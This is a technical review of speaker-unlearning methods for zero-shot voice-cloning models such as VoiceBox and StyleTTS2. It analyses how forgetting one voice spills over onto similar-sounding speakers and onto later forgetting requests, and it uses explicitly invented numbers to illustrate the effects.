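Some made-up numbers help to show what similarity could do to a retained speaker. Suppose that a modified model treats each prompt in one of two ways: it either copies the voice or responds as it would to the forgotten speaker. Let the chance of the second response depend on s, the prompt's SIM with the forgotten speaker's voice:

p(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s − 0.60) / 0.05)).

This is a logistic curve with its midpoint at 0.60 and a scale of 0.05, which sets its steepness. No study has measured such a curve for a voice model, and both values are invented.

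| SIM with the forgotten speaker | Chance of being treated as forgotten |
|---|---|
| 0.09 | under 0.01% |
| 0.40 | 2% |
| 0.50 | 12% |
| 0.60 | 50% |
| 0.65 | 73% |
| 0.70 | 88% |

Forgetting a speaker does not affect the cloning of a typical retained speaker, whose similarity to the forgotten one is 0.09. For retained speakers who sound more like the forgotten one, cloning fails in 2 percent of attempts at a similarity of 0.40 and in 73 percent at 0.65.

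Recordings of a forgotten speaker can also differ from one another. In the 2026 VoiceBox study, real recordings of one person had similarity scores as low as 0.46. On this curve, the model copies the forgotten speaker's voice from 94 percent of genuine clips that score 0.46. Lowering the midpoint to 0.31 would make the model refuse 95 percent of those clips, but it would also refuse 86 percent of clips from a neighbour at 0.40.

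A steeper curve doesn't solve this. The neighbour at 0.65 is more similar to the forgotten speaker's usual voice than the forgotten speaker's own clip is at 0.46, so any similarity cut-off low enough to include the clip also includes the neighbour. To separate them, the model would have to use some difference between the two people that SIM doesn't measure.

### The test on similar clips

Kim and colleagues tested similar voices directly in an appendix to the 2025 paper. Their prompts were the retained speakers' clips that had a SIM above 0.40 with at least one forgotten speaker's clip. The percentages below, calculated from their scores, show each method's loss relative to the original model on the same clips.

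| Model | SIM, all retained clips | Loss | SIM, similar clips | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.649 | | 0.637 | |
| Negative gradient | 0.437 | 33% | 0.393 | 38% |
| KL maximisation | 0.408 | 37% | 0.316 | 50% |
| SGU | 0.523 | 19% | 0.411 | 35% |
| TGU | 0.631 | 2.8% | 0.622 | 2.4% |

Three of the four methods harmed the similar clips more than retained clips in general, and SGU's loss nearly doubled. This is the clearest sign in the VoiceBox experiments that spillover depends on similarity. It also fits the suspicion that SGU's training examples are too much like cloning. A network that learned to ignore a voice in that layout would most readily ignore similar-sounding prompts.

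SGU's average of 0.411 for similar clips could arise in two ways. The model might copy every similar clip somewhat worse, or it might copy about two thirds of them at its usual 0.523 and treat the rest like forgotten speakers, at 0.194. In the second case, some people could no longer use the model to clone their voices at all. The paper's table gives only averages, so it doesn't show which happened.

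TGU did no extra harm to retained speakers who sound like a forgotten one. Kim and colleagues conclude that it keeps its performance even when the two voices closely resemble each other. The result rules out damage as large as SGU's at the level of similarity tested, but it is weaker evidence about voices that are closely alike.

One reason is that the selected clips were unusual in other ways. The original model had a WER of 4.96 on them, compared with 2.1 on all retained clips, and even the real recordings scored 2.94 against 2.2. The subset may be small enough for a few difficult clips to raise its WER this much, but the paper doesn't give its size. Any further training might also degrade the model's output more on difficult clips, whichever speaker it is forgetting. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes an image generator that got worse at drawing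 two things it already drew poorly, whichever concept the researchers erased. However, the original model copied the selected voices almost as well as the others (0.637 against 0.649), so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain SGU's extra loss.

The test could also miss serious harm to closer neighbours. On the invented curve, a clip at 0.43 has a 3 percent chance of being treated as forgotten. Each such failure lowers SIM by about 0.47, so the average SIM of such clips would fall by 0.015. If the subset had 50 clips, and the before-and-after change typically varied by 0.1 from clip to clip, the average would have a standard error of 0.1 / √50 = 0.014. A fall of 0.015 would therefore be hard to detect, even though the same model would treat a neighbour at 0.65 as forgotten nearly three times in four.

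### The correlation test

The appendix has a second test, for TGU only, which uses retained clips at every level of resemblance. For each clip, Kim and colleagues took its highest SIM with any forgotten speaker's clip. They correlated this with the SIM between the clip and TGU's output for it (r = 0.14, p = 0.0003).

They argue that if the model had mistaken retained speakers for forgotten ones, the clips most like a forgotten speaker would have given the worst copies, and the correlation would have been strongly negative. They found a weak positive correlation, and conclude that TGU's output is generally independent of how closely a retained speaker resembles a forgotten one.

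The correlation is weak. Squaring r gives about 0.02, so resemblance accounts for about 2 percent of the variance in cloning scores. The small p-value means only that a correlation of this size would be unlikely if the true value were zero. Together, r and p suggest a sample of about 660 clips. LibriSpeech's clean test portion has 40 readers, and clips by the same reader aren't independent, so the p-value is probably too small.

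A more serious problem is that the paper doesn't report the same correlation for the original model. It could well have been positive already, because a clean recording of a fairly typical voice may score higher with the verifier in every comparison, both with other people's clips and with its own copy. If the original correlation was also 0.14, forgetting didn't change it, but if it was 0.30, forgetting lowered it by hurting the similar voices.

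A few badly affected people would also be easy to overlook. Suppose resemblance averages 0.25 (SD 0.08) and cloning scores average 0.63 (SD 0.10). If three of 660 clips had a resemblance of 0.60 and their cloning scores fell to zero, r would fall by only about 0.1, for example from 0.24 to 0.14.

The original model's scores would settle most of this. One could subtract each clip's SIM after forgetting from its SIM before, then plot the loss against resemblance to the forgotten speaker. Comparing each clip with itself would control for how hard it is to copy, and damage confined to the most similar speakers would show up at one end of the plot.

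### How similar is 0.40?

Two recordings of one person normally have a SIM above 0.40, but few pairs of strangers reach it, so most of the selected clips were probably not far above it. A sibling with nearly the same voice, or a skilled impressionist, could score much higher. The researchers didn't choose any speakers for resemblance, so any pairs that close would be there by chance.

The selection rule may also have admitted retained speakers who don't sound like a forgotten one, because one match above 0.40 with any forgotten clip was enough. If two unrelated clips had a 1 in 500 chance of scoring that high, a retained clip compared with 200 forgotten clips would have a 33 percent chance of at least one such match, treating the comparisons as independent. Averaging each person's embeddings over many clips would reduce these accidental matches.

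### What image studies have measured

Researchers also remove concepts, such as a dog breed or a celebrity, from image generators, and they have studied the effect on similar concepts there in more detail. *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that evaluations of image generators increasingly report how well a model retains the concepts closest to the erased one.

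Thakral, Glaser and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion-based Foundation Models*, erased dog breeds, flowers and birds. For each one, they found the five most similar classes by comparing average image embeddings, then checked whether an image classifier still recognised the model's pictures of those five. They also ran the more common test, on a set of classes with little in common, such as a church and a golf ball. The table shows one result from each test. FADE is the team's own method, and the others are earlier.

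| Erasure method | Unrelated classes recognised after erasing the English springer | Five nearest neighbours recognised after erasing the Welsh springer spaniel |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 69% | 20% |
| Receler | 76% | 2% |
| SPM | 81% | 65% |
| FADE | 84% | 93% |

The columns come from different breeds and classifiers, so the exact differences between them mean little. But Receler looks acceptable in the first column, where the unmodified generator scored 86 percent, even though it erased nearly all of the neighbours in the second. A speech study that reports only an average over all retained speakers provides the equivalent of the first column, so it could miss similar damage to voices that resemble the forgotten one.

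Thakral and colleagues also plotted accuracy against similarity. ESD began to fail at a similarity of about 78 percent, Receler at 80 percent and SPM beyond 90 percent. These figures come from an image encoder and can't be converted to SIM, but they show roughly how close a neighbour has to be before each method harms it. The scatter plot in Kim and colleagues' appendix is a near equivalent for voices, but it lacks the scores before forgetting and covers only TGU.

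Then 40 people judged the pictures. FADE's combined score for erasing the target and keeping its neighbours had been between 95 and 99 out of 100 when classifiers were used. It fell to 59 with human judges, which was still the best of the methods compared. Automatic scores can evidently make neighbours look much better preserved than they appear to people. The 25 listeners in the VoiceBox study rated ordinary retained speakers, so nobody has checked TGU's results for similar voices by ear.

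An obvious remedy for spillover is to add the neighbours to the data that training protects. Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, tried this with an image generator after erasing cats from it. Protecting tigers and panthers improved the pictures of those animals, though not to their original quality. As they protected more neighbours, cats gradually reappeared. They show this in sample pictures and give no rate, but the invented curve would predict the same trade-off. If it holds for voices, protecting a forgotten speaker's sound-alikes could bring back part of the forgotten voice.

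In *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026) suppressed eight celebrities in an image generator by altering its internal signals during generation, and named four neighbours for each. A face recogniser then compared pictures generated before and after suppression. Similarity was 0.160 for the suppressed celebrities and 0.760 for the neighbours. But Barack Obama's neighbours were Joe Biden, Donald Trump, Narendra Modi and Abraham Lincoln, who resemble him more in profession than in appearance, so look-alikes are largely untested here too.

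Shivam and colleagues measured how similarly the generator itself represents two people's names, rather than relying only on an external measure of similarity. A check like this would be useful for speech. VoiceBox copies accent, pace and background noise along with the voice, so the clips it confuses may not be the ones a speaker verifier scores as similar.

### A decisive test

A proper test would begin with pairs of people who sound alike. LibriHeavy's 7,000 readers form about 24.5 million pairs. If only one pair in a million had a SIM of 0.6, there would be about 24 such pairs, though the researchers would have to check that none was a single reader listed under two names. Recordings of siblings could supply more pairs.

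With 30 pairs at each of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the experiment could run as follows.

1. Average each person's embeddings over many clips before matching the pairs, so that one lucky clip doesn't make two strangers look alike.
2. Choose a control for each neighbour: a retained speaker whom the original model copies equally well, but whose SIM with the forgotten speaker is about 0.1.
3. Make the model forget one member of each pair, and leave the neighbour and the control out of the training data for forgetting.
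4. Generate the same sentences from the neighbour's and the control's clips with the original and the modified model, using the same starting noise in both.
5. Subtract the control's loss from the neighbour's. If the neighbour falls from 0.64 to 0.50 and the control from 0.64 to 0.62, resemblance accounts for 0.14 − 0.02 = 0.12.
6. Test the forgotten speakers on a wide range of their own clips, including untypical ones, because a model can easily spare the neighbours by forgetting too little.

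The results should include the share of each neighbour's clips that the model no longer copies, as well as the average. Thirty neighbours per level would be enough to detect a curve as steep as the invented one. That curve has failure rates of 12, 50 and 88 percent at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and testing one clip from each of 30 people would give standard errors between 6 and 9 percentage points. A second round could add the neighbours' recordings to the retained training data to test whether this protects their voices and whether the forgotten voices return.

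Human listeners would first compare the neighbour's real voice with copies made before and after forgetting, and say whether each copy sounded like the same person. People who know the forgotten speaker would then listen to the neighbour's copies. If they mistook these copies for the forgotten speaker, anyone with a clip of the neighbour could still impersonate that speaker, however well the forgetting had worked on the speaker's own clips. Blocking the neighbour's voice as well would prevent this, but the neighbour could then no longer use the model to clone their own voice. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this conflict in their impact statement but do not say how to resolve it.

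## Training StyleTTS2 to substitute another voice for 1, 15 and 100 people

In the 2025 VoiceBox experiments, the model had to forget at most ten people. A public service could receive many more requests, and as the list of forgotten speakers grows, a given retained speaker is more likely to sound like someone on it. Lertpetchpun and colleagues at the University of Southern California trained StyleTTS2 to forget 1, 15 and 100 people. With 100 people on the list, most of their models treated forgotten and retained speakers almost alike.

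The first version of this study was *Targeted Speaker Poisoning Framework in Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech* by Trachu, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2026). In its abstract, the team claimed "strong privacy" for up to 15 people and attributed the difficulty at 100 to overlap between voices. The later version has a new title, and in its abstract they claim effective suppression rather than strong privacy for up to 15. They also add a comparison of seen and unseen speakers, and describe worst-case leakage as an open problem whenever the model must forget several people. The figures below come from the later version.

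### The style vector

StyleTTS2, a synthesizer from 2023, uses a network called the style encoder to compress a clip into a style vector, a list of 256 numbers that captures how the person sounds and speaks. Other networks use this vector and the text to predict the length, pitch and loudness of each speech sound, and a decoder generates the audio. VoiceBox has no such summary of the voice and works directly from the prompt's spectrogram.

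For a new sentence, StyleTTS2 generates a new style vector with a diffusion module. The module starts from 256 random numbers and removes noise from them in several steps, guided by the text and by the encoder's vector for the prompt. The resulting vector should describe how the person in the prompt might say the sentence. Nearly all the variation among StyleTTS2's outputs for the same text comes from this vector.

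Lertpetchpun and colleagues train only the diffusion module. If it outputs another person's style vector when given a forgotten speaker's clip, the decoder will produce speech in that other person's voice. The networks responsible for pronunciation and sound quality do not change, so forgetting should do little harm to the speech itself.

The style encoder can still describe a forgotten speaker's voice, and the decoder originally learned to speak from the encoder's vectors. Because both are unchanged, someone with the model's weights could probably recover the voice by skipping the diffusion module and passing the encoder's vector straight to the decoder. Lertpetchpun and colleagues leave attempts to recover a voice to future work.

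### Swapping the clip and keeping the target

The training examples resemble ordinary StyleTTS2 training, except that the clip and the target sometimes come from different people.

1. Choose a recording of a retained speaker, with its text, and obtain a target style vector s for it.
2. With probability 0.5, use a forgotten speaker's clip as the prompt. Otherwise use a clip of the retained speaker.
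3. Train the diffusion module to produce s from this prompt and text, with the squared error as the penalty.

Half of the examples train the module to copy retained speakers, and the other half train it to replace a forgotten speaker's voice with a retained speaker's. The replacement voice changes from example to example.

The team's two methods differ in where s comes from. In teacher-guided poisoning (TGP), a frozen copy of the original model generates it. In encoder-guided poisoning (EGP), the style encoder computes it from the retained speaker's real recording. TGP takes the idea of a frozen teacher from TGU, but Kim and colleagues' teacher generated speech from text alone, in a voice that need not belong to anyone. TGP and EGP substitute the voices of real people, who may object to strangers hearing their voices whenever somebody tries to clone a forgotten speaker.

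Lertpetchpun and colleagues also tried adding a triplet loss, which pushes the output away from the forgotten speaker explicitly. Let ŝ be the module's style vector, s the retained target and f the style vector of a forgotten speaker, and let d be the distance between two vectors. Then

L_triplet = max(0, d(ŝ, s) − d(ŝ, f) + 0.3).

The loss reaches zero once ŝ is closer to the target than to the forgotten speaker by at least the margin of 0.3. If ŝ is 0.2 from the target and 0.4 from the forgotten speaker, the loss is 0.2 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.1, and training continues to adjust ŝ. If the distances are 0.2 and 0.6, the formula gives −0.1, which is raised to zero, and the adjustment stops. This loss therefore has a minimum, unlike the reversed losses that ruined VoiceBox's speech.

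The loss may be unable to reach its minimum when the two speakers sound alike. For straight-line distance, d(ŝ, f) − d(ŝ, s) can't exceed d(s, f), the distance between the two speakers. If they are only 0.1 apart, the loss can't fall below 0.2, so training keeps adjusting the module even when it hits the target exactly.

### A random voice or an average one

Random targets carry the same risk here as in VoiceBox, because a network that predicted them directly by least squares would learn to output their average. If one number in the style vector is +1 for half of the retained speakers and −1 for the other half, the network would output 0 for that number on every forgotten speaker's clip. A constant output would hide the forgotten speaker's identity, since it contains no information about the prompt. But it wouldn't be a retained speaker's voice, and the decoder might handle such an unusual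 style vector badly.

StyleTTS2's published diffusion code avoids this. During training it adds noise to the target and gives the module the noisy version as an additional input:

x = s + σn,

L = w(σ)·‖D(x, σ, y, c) − s‖².

Here n is random noise from a normal distribution, σ sets its strength, D is the diffusion module, y is the text and c is the prompt. The weight w(σ) balances the noise levels. Because x contains some information about the random target, the module doesn't have to predict it from the clip alone.

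In the example with +1 and −1, the best possible output is tanh(x/σ²), where tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to +1. If x is 0.3 and the noise is strong (σ = 1), the target has a 65 percent chance of being +1, and the best output is 0.29. At σ = 0.5, the chance is 92 percent and the best output is 0.83. At σ = 0.2, the best output is practically 1. StyleTTS2 lowers σ step by step as it generates speech, so an output that starts slightly closer to +1 ends up almost exactly there, while a different draw of noise can lead to −1. VoiceBox's flow matching produces distinct voices in much the same way.

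One part of StyleTTS2's ordinary training could still favour an average. The settings file gives equal weight to the loss above and to a "style reconstruction loss", which compares a finished style vector with the target. The finished vector is generated from fresh noise, without information about which retained speaker is the target, so this loss favours values near the average. If the poisoning runs used this loss, the substitute voices may vary less than the retained speakers' voices do.

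None of the study's scores measures whether the model produces the same substitute voice each time it is given a forgotten speaker's clip. A simple check would be to generate 20 outputs from one such clip and measure their SIM with one another. High scores would mean that the substitute voice was consistent.

### A single score for both aims

Lertpetchpun and colleagues ran their experiments on LibriTTS-R, a collection of audiobook recordings with cleaned-up sound. They used no human listeners and measured SIM between prompt and output with a verifier based on WavLM, a large network trained on unlabelled speech. StyleTTS2's developers had used WavLM in training to judge how natural the output sounded, so the verifier is not fully independent of the synthesizer.

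The main score is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen output for a retained speaker matches its prompt better than a randomly chosen output for a forgotten speaker matches its own. For example, suppose three retained outputs have a SIM of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.70, and two forgotten ones have 0.80 and 0.60. The retained output has the higher SIM in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A model that imitates retained and forgotten speakers equally well should score about 0.5.

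The study includes an ideal filter for comparison. The filter always identifies the speaker correctly, and it replaces any clip of a forgotten speaker with one of a retained speaker before the input reaches the original model.

| Model | AUC, 1 forgotten | AUC, 15 forgotten | AUC, 100 forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Original with ideal filter | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
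| TGP | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| EGP | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| EGP with triplet loss | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.64 |

All of these forgotten speakers were in StyleTTS2's training data. The ideal filter scores about 0.9, not 1, because two strangers' voices sometimes match better than a prompt and a poor copy of it. When one speaker is forgotten, EGP scores 0.79, roughly three quarters of the way from the original model's score to the ideal filter's. For 100 speakers, EGP gets only about a fifth of the way, and TGP about a tenth.

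EGP did better than TGP at every list size in this table. Lertpetchpun and colleagues suggest that the teacher's generated targets add unnecessary noise and that the encoder provides a cleaner target. They also cite earlier work in which a student network had difficulty improving on a teacher of the same size. The noisier target seems the more direct explanation because it also applies to the retained speakers. TGP teaches the module to imitate copies of their voices, each with its own errors.

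### What the averages show

The AUC falls when the model copies retained speakers less well or forgotten speakers better. SIM scores measure these changes separately. Each cell below gives the average SIM for retained speakers, then for forgotten speakers.

| Model | 1 forgotten | 15 forgotten | 100 forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.87 / 0.88 | 0.87 / 0.88 | 0.87 / 0.88 |
| Original with ideal filter | 0.87 / 0.63 | 0.87 / 0.63 | 0.87 / 0.64 |
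| TGP | 0.85 / 0.77 | 0.81 / 0.72 | 0.79 / 0.78 |
| EGP | 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.87 / 0.74 | 0.83 / 0.81 |
| EGP with triplet loss | 0.87 / 0.48 | 0.85 / 0.71 | 0.78 / 0.72 |

The ideal filter outputs a copy of another person's voice, which still has a SIM of 0.63 with the forgotten speaker's prompt. A SIM of about 0.63 therefore counts as complete forgetting with this verifier, whereas pairs of strangers averaged 0.09 with the verifier in the VoiceBox study. When one speaker was forgotten, TGP and EGP both lowered that speaker's SIM from 0.88 to 0.77, less than half of the way to 0.63.

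With an average of 0.77, some outputs could still be good copies. If the retained and forgotten scores were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 0.79 and a difference of 0.11 between the averages would imply a standard deviation of about 0.10. About one in six outputs for the forgotten speaker would then exceed 0.86, the verifier's default threshold for treating two clips as the same person. Someone who generated ten outputs and kept the best would pass the threshold about 85 percent of the time, if the attempts were independent. This is a rough estimate, but an impersonator needs only one good copy, so the share of outputs above the threshold is worth reporting alongside the average.

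### The cost of the triplet loss

Adding the triplet loss to EGP lowered the single forgotten speaker's SIM to 0.48, well below the 0.63 of a stranger's voice. An output that resembles the prompt less than a stranger does is probably not an ordinary human voice. Two other scores support this, the WER and a network's prediction of how natural listeners would find the speech on a scale from 1 to 5. Both scores below are for forgotten speakers' prompts.

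| Score and method | 1 forgotten | 15 forgotten | 100 forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| WER, EGP | 3.00 | 2.85 | 2.91 |
| WER, EGP with triplet loss | 7.86 | 3.94 | 5.25 |
| Naturalness, EGP | 4.29 | 4.30 | 4.28 |
| Naturalness, EGP with triplet loss | 3.38 | 4.01 | 3.74 |

The original model had a WER of about 2.8 and a naturalness of about 4.3, so plain EGP had almost no effect on speech quality. Adding the triplet loss more than doubled the WER when one speaker was forgotten. Lertpetchpun and colleagues conjecture that this loss pushes the style vector outside the range of natural voices, where the decoder has not been trained.

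Substituting another voice for one speaker doesn't worsen the results for retained speakers. Their SIM remains at 0.87, and their WER is 2.89, compared with 2.90 under plain EGP. With 100 forgotten speakers, the retained speakers' WER rises to 3.67, compared with 2.97 under plain EGP, and their SIM drops to 0.78.

Adding the triplet loss to TGP had little effect. It raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.74 for one speaker but lowered it from 0.66 to 0.64 for 15 speakers and from 0.53 to 0.51 for 100, the score expected of an unmodified model.

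### Spillover that grows with the list

Under TGP, retained speakers' SIM fell from 0.87 to 0.85 when the model forgot one person, to 0.81 for 15 and to 0.79 for 100. A stranger's voice already scores about 0.63, so the average retained speaker lost about 8, 25 and 33 percent of the similarity that cloning adds.

Under TGP, forgotten speakers lost about 44, 64 and 40 percent with 1, 15 and 100 people on the list, calculated in the same way. TGP suppressed the forgotten voices more with 15 people (0.72) than with one (0.77), but its AUC still fell, partly because of the harm to retained speakers. With 100 people, retained and forgotten speakers had similar losses. If each output were either a normal copy or a stranger's voice, the model would be producing a stranger's voice for about 33 percent of retained clips and 40 percent of forgotten ones.

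With EGP, the model could be trained to forget more people before it got worse at copying the retained speakers. Their SIM was unchanged at 15 people and dropped to 0.83 at 100. The forgotten speakers' SIM went back up from 0.74 to 0.81, so a longer list also weakened the forgetting.

As with SGU on VoiceBox, we can't tell from the averages whether the model got slightly worse at copying every retained speaker or could no longer copy a quarter of them at all. Sorting the retained speakers by their resemblance to the nearest forgotten speaker would help here too, and forgetting 100 people would provide many more close pairs than the VoiceBox experiments had.

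### Crowding, or too little practice?

Lertpetchpun and colleagues attribute the decline to crowding. As the list of forgotten speakers grows, they occupy overlapping regions of the space of voices, so pushing the output away from one speaker pushes it towards another. If voices lay along a line, with forgotten speakers at 0 and 1 and the model's output at 0.3, pushing the output away from the speaker at 0 would move it towards the speaker at 1. A style vector has 256 dimensions, so the output can move away from a speaker in many more directions, but real voices probably occupy only a small part of that space.

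This fits the results for the triplet loss, which helped EGP far less with 15 or 100 people than with one. But it can't be the whole explanation, because plain TGP and EGP also almost stopped separating the groups at 100 people, and they never push the output away from anyone. With 100 forgotten speakers, EGP did better with the push (0.64) than without it (0.57).

Crowding could affect the plain methods differently. The module has to determine from the prompt whether to copy the voice. One forgotten speaker has a limited number of close neighbours, but when 100 are scattered among the retained speakers, most retained voices are close to a forgotten one. The module must then learn many fine distinctions, and where it fails, it either stops copying a retained speaker's voice or continues to copy a forgotten speaker's.

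Another possible cause, unrelated to how voices are arranged, is that each forgotten speaker gets a smaller share of the training examples as the list grows. Forgotten speakers' clips make up half of the examples however long the list is. If the clips are spread evenly, a single forgotten speaker gets 50 percent of all examples, each of 15 gets 3.3 percent, and each of 100 gets 0.5 percent. Unless training lasted proportionally longer for the longer lists, the module was trained on far fewer examples of each person. That could explain why the forgetting weakened at 100. It doesn't as easily explain why the retained speakers were copied less well, since their clips always make up the other half.

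An experiment could separate the two causes by holding the number of examples per forgotten speaker constant. It could also compare 100 people chosen at random with 100 who all sound alike. The second group should be harder for the triplet loss if crowding among the forgotten speakers is the problem, but easier if the number of boundaries with retained speakers matters more, because its members occupy a single region and have fewer neighbours outside it.

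### Seen and unseen speakers

Lertpetchpun and colleagues expected seen speakers to be harder to forget because the original training optimised the model directly on their voices, whereas it produces an unseen voice by generalising from others. The AUC scores for the trained models are consistent with this expectation in every row.

| Model | 1 seen | 1 unseen | 15 seen | 15 unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
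| Original | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| TGP | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| EGP | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| EGP with triplet loss | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

In the one-speaker comparison, the original model already copied the unseen speaker a little less well than the retained ones, so the AUC was 0.59 before any forgetting. From that starting point, EGP raised the AUC by 0.29 for the unseen speaker, compared with 0.32 for the seen one. If each setting used only one person, the gap could also come from differences between the two people rather than from whether the model had trained on them.

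EGP with the triplet loss had the highest score in the table, 0.99, but its speech was badly damaged. Its WER was 9.15 and its predicted naturalness 2.29 on the unseen speaker's prompts, compared with 2.79 and 4.31 for plain EGP. The distortion itself lowers SIM, so part of the separation comes from damaged speech rather than a successful change of voice.

The result for 15 speakers is more convincing because the original model's SIM was no lower for the unseen group than for the seen one, but most of the differences are small. Under plain EGP, the forgotten speakers' SIM was 0.74 whether or not the model had trained on them. Under TGP, it was 0.73 for the unseen group and 0.72 for the seen one. TGP's AUC was higher for unseen speakers largely because it did less harm to retained speakers in that run, with their SIM at 0.84 compared with 0.81 in the run for seen speakers.

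The evidence suggests that StyleTTS2 forgets unseen speakers somewhat better than seen ones, most clearly when TGP is used to forget a single person. In the VoiceBox study, TGU suppressed one seen speaker slightly more than one unseen speaker, with SIMs of 0.164 and 0.186 respectively. Neither study suggests that forgetting will fail for someone outside the training data.

### The worst case

SIM compares an output only with its own prompt, so it doesn't detect when the model responds to one forgotten speaker's clip in another forgotten speaker's voice. Under what the team calls the strong privacy condition, the output should resemble none of the forgotten speakers. The team tests this with Forget Set Similarity (FSSIM), which compares the outputs with all the forgotten speakers. Avg-FSSIM is the average of these scores, and Max-FSSIM is the highest.

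Avg-FSSIM is of little use because averaging hides an output's close match with the person it copies. With 15 seen speakers on the list, the trained models scored between 0.69 and 0.72, which Lertpetchpun and colleagues note is below the threshold of 0.86. But the original model, which has forgotten no one, scored better than all of them, at 0.67. An output with a SIM of 0.88 with the person it copies and about 0.655 with each of the other 14 would get that same average, since (0.88 + 14 × 0.655) / 15 = 0.67.

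The Max-FSSIM scores look more alarming. They were 0.91 for every trained model with 15 seen speakers, and between 0.91 and 0.95 with 100. The team concludes that the models still generate speech very similar to that of at least one person on the list.

These scores may not show how well the model forgot. The ideal filter also had a Max-FSSIM of 0.91 for 15 speakers and 0.94 for 100, although it never lets the model receive a forgotten speaker's clip. Its outputs copy retained speakers, so the high scores can't come from a forgotten speaker's prompt affecting the output. Either some retained speaker sounds like a forgotten one, or the verifier gave a high score to two voices that people would easily tell apart.

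A maximum also tends to rise with the number of comparisons. As an invented example, suppose the team generated ten outputs per forgotten speaker and compared each with everyone on the list, and that unrelated voices had a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring above 0.91. With 15 people, there would be 150 × 15 = 2,250 comparisons and about 0.2 such matches. With 100 people, there would be 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 comparisons and about 10 matches. Some of the increase from 0.91 to 0.94 would therefore be expected even if the model forgot each person equally well.

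The score fell in some runs. With 15 unseen speakers, TGP lowered it from 0.91 to 0.88 with no loss of intelligibility. EGP with the triplet loss lowered it to 0.81, below the threshold, but the WER on forgotten speakers' prompts rose to 18.17.

The difference between each model's Max-FSSIM and the ideal filter's would be more informative. For 15 seen speakers, it is zero for every method. For 100, it is +0.01 for TGP, zero for EGP and −0.03 for EGP with the triplet loss. Listeners could then judge whether the two clips in each of the highest-scoring pairs sound like the same person. If they do, the substitute voice would be a near-copy of someone who had asked to be forgotten, and the training would need to draw substitutes only from retained speakers who sound unlike everyone on the list.

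## Forgetting speakers one request after another

In the experiments so far, the researchers knew from the start whom the model had to forget, and they trained on all of those people's recordings together. A company that offers voice cloning would get requests at different times. In the 2026 VoiceBox study, Kim and colleagues applied TGU to one person after another and found that forgetting the second person brought back most of the first person's voice. Their own method, CORTIS, forgot five people one after another without bringing back the earlier voices, but it made the model noticeably worse at copying everyone else.

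### Two conditions that conflict

Kim and colleagues set two conditions for a realistic test:

- Requests arrive one at a time. The provider starts from the model that the previous request left behind and doesn't know who will ask next.
- After handling a request, the provider deletes the person's recordings. It also deletes older versions of the model, because the original can still clone everybody. It may keep the recordings of retained speakers.

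The second condition comes from data-protection laws such as the European Union's GDPR, which let people ask a company to erase their personal data.

After each request, the new model must still avoid reproducing the voice of anyone who made an earlier request. The obvious method is to train again on all of their recordings, but the provider would then have to store audio of people who asked for deletion. If it deletes the audio, it has no examples to train on to keep those voices forgotten. Kim and colleagues call this the data retention paradox. The study assumes that nobody lets the provider keep audio for this purpose, though some people might agree to a few minutes.

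### How a forgotten voice comes back

The team took five of the ten LibriHeavy readers from the 2025 study and had VoiceBox forget them in a fixed order. The retained speakers were again the LibriSpeech readers. The table gives SIM after each of the first three requests.

| Model | 1st speaker | 2nd speaker | 3rd speaker | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.721 | 0.674 | 0.866 | 0.649 |
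| TGU, after request 1 | 0.164 | | | 0.624 |
| TGU, after request 2 | 0.612 | 0.198 | | 0.563 |
| TGU, after request 3 | 0.603 | 0.546 | 0.180 | 0.582 |
| SGU, after request 1 | 0.165 | | | 0.479 |
| SGU, after request 2 | 0.178 | 0.075 | | 0.348 |
| SGU, after request 3 | 0.233 | 0.101 | 0.192 | 0.315 |

TGU worked each time for the person who had just asked, but the second request reversed 80 percent of the first speaker's drop in SIM, and the third reversed nearly as much of the second speaker's. Kim and colleagues call this catastrophic re-learning. After the second request, the model kept 85 percent of its original SIM for the first speaker (0.612, down from 0.721) and 87 percent for retained speakers, so it treated the first speaker almost the same as anyone else. Kim and colleagues write in their abstract that a new request "fully revives" earlier speakers, which looks like an exaggeration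 because the first speaker's SIM stayed below its original level, although retained speakers' SIM had fallen by almost as much.

During the second request, TGU's forgetting term covers only the second speaker, because the provider has deleted the first speaker's recordings. The retained term still trains the network to copy thousands of other readers. This training also makes the network better at copying the first speaker, and the loss no longer has a term to prevent that.

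The early phase of training on each new request may also make this worse. In the 2025 runs, the retained speakers' SIM dropped early in training and then recovered. If this happens at every request, the network relearns general voice cloning each time, and the second time it has no examples that teach it to exclude the first speaker.

The study does not test whether further training on retained speakers is enough by itself to bring back a forgotten voice. To test this, researchers could keep training the model on retained speakers after the first request, with nobody new to forget, and check whether the first voice returns. If it does, ordinary maintenance, such as further training to improve sound quality, could also undo earlier requests.

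SGU kept the model from copying the forgotten voices well, but by the third request the model copied most other voices poorly too. Its SIM for retained speakers was 0.315, far below the study's pass mark of 0.46 and only 0.08 above the 0.233 for the first forgotten speaker.

### Why smaller updates are not enough

Sequential requests cause a different problem in image generators. Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, removed 12 art styles, or 12 kinds of object, one after another. The removed concepts stayed removed, but after a handful of requests the generator could no longer draw many of the concepts it was meant to keep. Its weights drifted further from their original values with each request. When the team removed the same concepts all at once, the drift stayed nearly constant regardless of how many they removed.

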